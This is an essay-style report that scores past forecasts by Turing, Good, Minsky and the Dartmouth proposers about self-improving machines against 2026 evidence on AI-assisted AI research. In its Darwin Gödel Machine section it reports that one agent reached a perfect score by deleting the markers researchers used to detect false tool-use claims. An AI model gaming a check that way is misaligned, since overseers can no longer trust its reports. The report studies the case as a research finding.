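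If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the model received more than ten thousand times as much. Turing used the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as a yardstick and estimated it at 2 × 10⁹ binary digits. At four characters per token and five binary digits per character, the training text comes to 3 × 10¹⁴ digits, or about 150,000 copies of the encyclopaedia.

Comparing word counts is somewhat unfair, because a child also sees, touches and moves things, and has a brain shaped by evolution. Turing thought that most of the brain's storage was probably used for visual impressions. But he also hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism, and the gap in word counts is some evidence against that. It is hard to see how an infant that started with blank sheets could learn to talk from so few words, even with the help of its senses.

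"Work" could also mean the teacher's labor. No teacher selects each sentence for a language model or corrects the model, and most of the people who wrote the text had other purposes. Turing distinguished a mind's education from its "other experience", and training on internet text is more like other experience than education. He believed that the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text, which allows communication in only one direction.

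Turing was unsure whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He recommended trying both. Language models were developed in neither way, and learned English before most of them could see what the words referred to.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI still depends too heavily on data from people, and that future systems should learn mainly by acting in the world and observing the results. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, supports their case. On this view, AI makes too little use of one part of Turing's plan, in which the pupil learns from its own successes and failures.

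Chess, however, has rules that determine who has won. A machine that practices conversation or tries to run a company needs some other measure of success, which people must supply or train a machine to estimate. Good saw in 1959 that a machine without a teacher must be able to detect when it has improved. This problem matters more under Silver and Sutton's proposal, because a system that learns mostly from its own experience will repeat whatever scores well, including mistakes that don't lower its score.

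### The Dartmouth forecast and its aim

One aim of the Dartmouth workshop was to find out how to make machines "improve themselves". The aim had no date to check it against, but machines were soon improving by learning. By 1959 Samuel's checkers program could learn to play better than Samuel, and language models now gain nearly all their ability through training.

The proposers had expected a "truly intelligent" machine to improve itself, but improvement through learning turned out not to require such intelligence. Samuel's program could do little except play checkers, and a spam filter can do even less. The prediction that an intelligent machine would probably improve itself is therefore true but easy to satisfy if learning is enough. It is a much stronger claim if the machine must redesign itself, as some of the proposers may have meant.

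In a stricter sense, many current models do not "improve themselves". GPT-4.5 played 254 games with the persona in the first experiment, and the result of one game did not change how it played the next. It had learned earlier, in training that people planned and started. By contrast, interrogators in the 2023 study who had played more games were better at detecting the machine. Samuel's program adjusted its weights as it played, so it fits the phrase better than a far more capable model whose parameters stay fixed while people use it.

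The proposal contains only one claim with a time limit, that a selected group could make a significant advance on one or more problems in a summer. In Armstrong and Sotala's classification, this is a plan, meaning a prediction of what will happen if somebody carries out a certain program of work. Nobody carried out the program as described, because the group never worked together for the whole summer. If the workshop had produced nothing, the proposers could have answered that the condition was never met.

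The claim is also hard to confirm, because nobody had defined a "significant" advance. Solomonoff's machine for learning from worked examples may or may not qualify, since it existed only on paper.

The words "one or more" made the forecast even easier to meet. If each of the proposal's four aims had an independent 30 percent chance of a significant advance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. The proposers could thus have thought an advance unlikely on each aim, including self-improvement, and still have expected the forecast to come true.

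## How the forecasts of machines designing machines came out

A program that learns to play checkers may fulfil the Dartmouth proposal's prediction about self-improvement, but Good's forecasts require a machine that does design work. His dates all proved wrong. No machine set off explosive progress in science in 1978 by designing a better machine. By 1989 nobody had an artificial brain of the kind he meant. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000, or by 2004, the latest date his 1970 estimate allowed.

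### Good's claims one by one

Good's 1965 forecast had two parts, an argument about machine design and a date, and people often repeat only one. *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, on organism.earth, includes the argument but not the date. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records failed predictions, leaves out the argument and lists 2000 as the "predicted arrival". It counts the forecast as wrong because the century ended with no machine that matched general human intelligence.

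Good's forecast missed its date, but he had given it only better than even odds. A calibrated forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 55 percent chance should expect about 45 of them not to happen. Good's other claims need to be judged separately.

| Good's claim | Made | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A really useful artificial brain will take 13 to 30 years | 1959 | Wrong |
| Someone will develop one within a century, more likely than not | 1959 | Right, if today's language models count |
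| Machines will be of little use until they are close to designing better ones | 1959 | Doubtful |
| People will build an ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | Not yet |
| They will do so by the end of 2000 | 1965 | Wrong |
| An intelligence explosion will follow | 1965 | Untested |
| It will be the last invention people need to make | 1965 | Untested |
| A very large artificial neural network will probably help | 1965 | Well supported |
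| The machine will be good at language and learn partly by reinforcement | 1965 | Well supported |

Good was much better at guessing what the machines would be like than when they would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that efficient intelligent machines would combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. The computer would handle the parts of thinking that people had completely analyzed. This is a fair description of a language model that starts from random parameters and, once trained, can use ordinary programs to do arithmetic or search files.

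Good's claim about usefulness is harder to judge. Millions of people found language models useful from about 2022, when the models contributed little to the design of their successors. This counts against Good, who expected almost no interval between useful machines and excellent ones. But if machines take over the design work within the next few years, the transition will have lasted less than a decade, which he might have called short.

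The best models of 2026 outperform almost everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming. But Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, including AI research, and the leading companies still rely on people for that. His prediction of an intelligence explosion, as he stated it, therefore remains untested. Refuting it would require building such a machine and seeing no explosion follow.

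The design of better machines did not have to wait for ultraintelligence, however. AI systems already do some of it.

### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs and scores each new version. Google's Gemini models then propose edits. The system keeps the higher-scoring versions and includes them as examples in later prompts to the models.

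Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method, from 1969. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, and its most important result for self-improvement was to speed up the training of later Gemini models. It made one of the training routines 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

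One percent is a small gain. If every round of this process cut training time by another 1 percent, it would take 69 rounds to halve it:

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50

At one round every three months, that would take more than 17 years. The AlphaEvolve white paper described the gains as moderate and reported that each feedback loop took months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, changes more of itself. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own program, and tests the new version on programming tasks. The system adds working versions to the archive, even those that score worse than their parents, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one later.

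After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20 percent at the start. It had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for generating several solutions and choosing among them. The system improved only these parts of the agent, and the language model inside it stayed the same throughout.

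Zhang and Hu's team also tested whether improved agents were better at making further improvements. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents could not apply their new skills to the next generation. That run ended with a lower score, which is good evidence of a feedback loop, though in a narrow field where the task (writing code) is also the skill needed for self-improvement. A single run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, which limits how often anyone can repeat the comparison.

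The experiment also showed why it matters who judges the results. The researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the researchers' program used to detect such claims.

*Hyperagents*, a 2026 successor by Zhang and other colleagues, lets the system rewrite the procedure that produces new agents as well as the agents themselves. The system added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, which also helped it improve at other kinds of task. This is Good's type II learning, carried out by a machine that edits programs. People still chose the tasks and the scoring method.

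Such systems work on the software around a language model. Dejan's *How did the 1955 plan for AI go?*, which compares the Dartmouth plan with the AI of September 2026, notes that these systems do not train a new foundation model from scratch. We have to look inside the AI companies to see how far machines help with that training.

### Code written is not progress made

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic had reported earlier, in a post that Dejan quotes, that each engineer shipped about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as per quarter in 2024.

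These figures measure the amount of code, regardless of its value. Suppose a team of engineers used to write 1,000 lines a week. They still do, but Claude now writes another 9,000, mostly charts, extra tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered to make before. Claude writes 90 percent of the code and the team's output has risen tenfold, but the company has gained only the value of the extras. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used similar reasoning to guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 percent of their code.

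AI users report the same gap in their own work. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI tools, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR measured it. METR gave reasons to suspect that even these answers were too high.

Code also needs checking, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new constraint at Anthropic. If Claude writes a program in a minute and an engineer needs an hour to approve it, a model that writes twice as fast saves 30 seconds out of 61 minutes.

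### Research led by machines

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February.

Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This measure is closer to Good's idea than a count of code, because a researcher who leads a project has to decide what to try next.

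The estimate of 26 percent is less reliable than it looks because it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might rate Claude as leading a project when a person had supplied the main idea. The rise from under 1 percent is harder to attribute to such errors, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

Even an accurate figure would not tell us how much faster the research went. If people would otherwise have done the work that Claude led, and it now takes them no time, the same staff can do about 35 percent more:

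1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The gain is smaller if people spend time supervising Claude, or if they would have skipped much of the work. It could be larger if Claude chooses better experiments than they would have.

There is also no agreed way to convert faster researchers into faster progress, because experiments still need computers and time. Anthropic once estimated that overall progress would double only if the productivity gain were about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied that this would mean a roughly 40-fold speedup of people's work, and that a fivefold speedup would probably be enough to double progress. The same measured gain could therefore mean that progress is about to double or that it has hardly changed.

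### How fast the models improve

A more direct method is to measure how quickly new models improve. METR tried this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

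The result depends on some of METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speedup, perhaps 80 percent. On the simplest reading, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and would have been improving them about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. But METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

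Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

Anthropic's own published estimate had been slightly lower. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning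 threshold.

AI progress can speed up without machines doing the designing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. AI wrote only a small part of the code at companies like Anthropic at that time, so a new idea from human researchers can produce an acceleration about this large. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the speedup at Anthropic probably came on top of this earlier one.

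A single index may also make the acceleration look broader than it is. When Epoch AI looked at separate measures, it found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Both skills are useful in AI research, but a machine that improves quickly at them may improve slowly at choosing research questions, which has no automatic check.

In Good's explosion, the pace of improvement would keep rising, so a single doubling is not enough. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, they will gain 100 points in five years instead of 50. In an explosion, the yearly gain would go on rising, for example to 40 and then 80. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but one faster year cannot show whether the pace will keep rising. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues,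 2026) describes a workshop where experts disagreed about whether automating AI research would lead to rapid acceleration at all.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The report's first finding on research risks is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and its second is that machines are automating some components of the research while people remain involved. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Argon's documentation lists the thresholds for both automating and accelerating machine-learning research as "not reached".

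About six weeks after Argon's release, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

Both accounts may be right, though they seem to conflict. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own. He was also speaking after three further releases, and more frequent releases need not mean faster progress. A company could take an improvement it would once have launched as a single yearly release and launch it in four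 parts.

AI could also be a major factor in the gains without accelerating progress. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need more help every year just to keep up its old pace, as chip companies needed ever more researchers. We cannot tell from the October report or the November interview whether this happened, because neither compares the results with what people would have achieved alone.

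### How far the design version has come

The four questions from the start of the report show how much of Good's idea these cases fulfil.

| Question | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Anthropic in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Algorithms, training code and part of a chip | The program around a fixed language model | Code, experiments and new models |
| Who makes the change? | Gemini, on tasks that people set | The agent | Claude and people together |
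| Who judges it? | An evaluator that people wrote | Benchmarks that people chose | Staff and automatic tests, with METR checking the overall pace |
| Does it help the next change? | A little, over months | Yes, in programming | Probably, by an unknown amount |

Machines now do some of the work of designing better machines, and this has probably begun to speed up that work at Anthropic. If the speedup continues, it would meet the "prosaic" definition of recursive self-improvement, in which the productivity of AI laboratories starts to compound.

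Current AI does not meet the stronger definition of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines it as a system's ability to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company added, "We are not there yet." METR's findings in the autumn are consistent with this. According to Globaia's summary, the speedup comes mainly from AI that helps researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers did report "signs of life".

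People have now put machines to work on designing better ones, as Good imagined in 1959, though the machines work as members of a team. Good expected an explosion "at this point", but he was writing about a machine that people could leave to do the designing, and no such machine exists yet. On a looser reading, which is less fair to him, today's machines count and the point has arrived without an explosion.

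### Minsky under both versions

Minsky's 1961 forecast is the easiest of his to judge. He expected that simple networks modeled on the brain would never threaten to compete with deliberately designed programs. The leading AI systems are now networks of simple, neuron-like units, so he was wrong in substance. Although engineers carefully design the layout of these networks, training produces nearly all of what they can do, and he doubted that it could.

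In 1966 he wrote that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves. He didn't say when this would happen, and whether he was right depends on what counts as self-improvement. If learning is enough, he was wrong. Samuel's program had improved through experience seven years earlier, and many other learning programs followed, but for decades nothing resembling that process occurred.

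But Minsky knew about Samuel's program and still thought that existing programs were "not quite smart enough". He must have meant programs that understand how they work and can redesign themselves. On this reading, the first candidates appeared only in the 2020s, so his suggestion that programs were nearly smart enough was off by more than half a century. The Darwin Gödel Machine can read its own code, propose a change and test whether it helps, so it partly meets both of his conditions. It evolved rapidly for software, more than doubling its score in two weeks, but only on a limited task and with the same language model throughout. The forecast is therefore still open, with some early evidence in its favor.

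The forecast in *Life*, which Minsky disputed, was that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person by 1978 and would then educate itself to genius level within months. No machine had the general intelligence of an average person by 1978, so the date is wrong under either version.

If learning counts, the forecasts partly came true in board games. Google DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaZero had overtaken one of the strongest chess programs after about four hours of training against itself. Language models went from passable conversation to expert work in several fields over a few years, but this happened because people trained a series of new models, not because any single model educated itself to that level.

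If we count only design led by machines, the second claim is still untested, because nobody has built a machine with average human abilities and left it to redesign itself. Language models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but the machine forecast in *Life* also had to grease a car, which requires a robot.

| Statement | If learning counts | If only machine-led design counts |
|---|---|---|
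| 1966: self-improving programs start a rapid evolutionary process | Wrong | Open, with some early support |
| 1970: average human intelligence by 1973 to 1978 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1970: genius within months after that | Right for some games, not shown for general ability | Untested |

### One forecast with two scores

The choice of version can matter a lot when scoring a forecast. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave a 60 percent probability to "a self-improving machine by 2000". A common scoring method starts with 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the probability, and squares the result. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

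If learning programs count, the event happened, and the error is

(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

If only machine-led design counts, it did not happen, and the error is

(0 − 0.6)² = 0.36

An uninformed guess of 50 percent would score 0.25 under either definition. The forecaster's prediction therefore does better than that guess under one definition and worse under the other, even though the history is the same.

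The definition can also change which forecaster scores better. A rival who had given the same event only 20 percent would have an error of 0.64 if learning counts and 0.04 if it doesn't. A reviewer who chooses the definition after seeing the forecasts can therefore make either forecaster score better.

The remedy is to ask two questions from the start. The forecaster who answered 60 percent might have given 95 percent to a machine that improves through experience by 2000, and 20 percent to one that designs a better machine without human help by then. The errors would have been 0.0025 and 0.04, both much lower than a coin toss would give, and the two answers would have shown knowledge that the 60 percent concealed.

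Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built by 2000 can be scored because he defined the term. No such machine was built, so if his "more probable than not" meant 60 percent, the forecast's squared error was 0.36. The success of learning programs by then doesn't change that score.

Reviewers who ignore the difference between learning and design may credit a design forecast because programs learn. By 1978, computers had been learning to play checkers for about twenty years, but that doesn't support Good's guess that a machine would design a better machine by then. A similar mistake today would be to treat Claude's 90 percent share of Anthropic's code as proof of an intelligence explosion, when the code could come from a tool that people direct at every step.

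A forecast that machines would learn from experience can be right even if no intelligence explosion followed. Ashby argued in 1952 that a machine could outplay its designer by using information from its own experience. Samuel's checkers program did so within seven years, so Ashby was right, even though the program never designed anything. Turing proposed that people could educate a simple program, his "child machine", until it had an adult's abilities. We should likewise judge that proposal by what trained machines can do, whether or not they ever design their successors.
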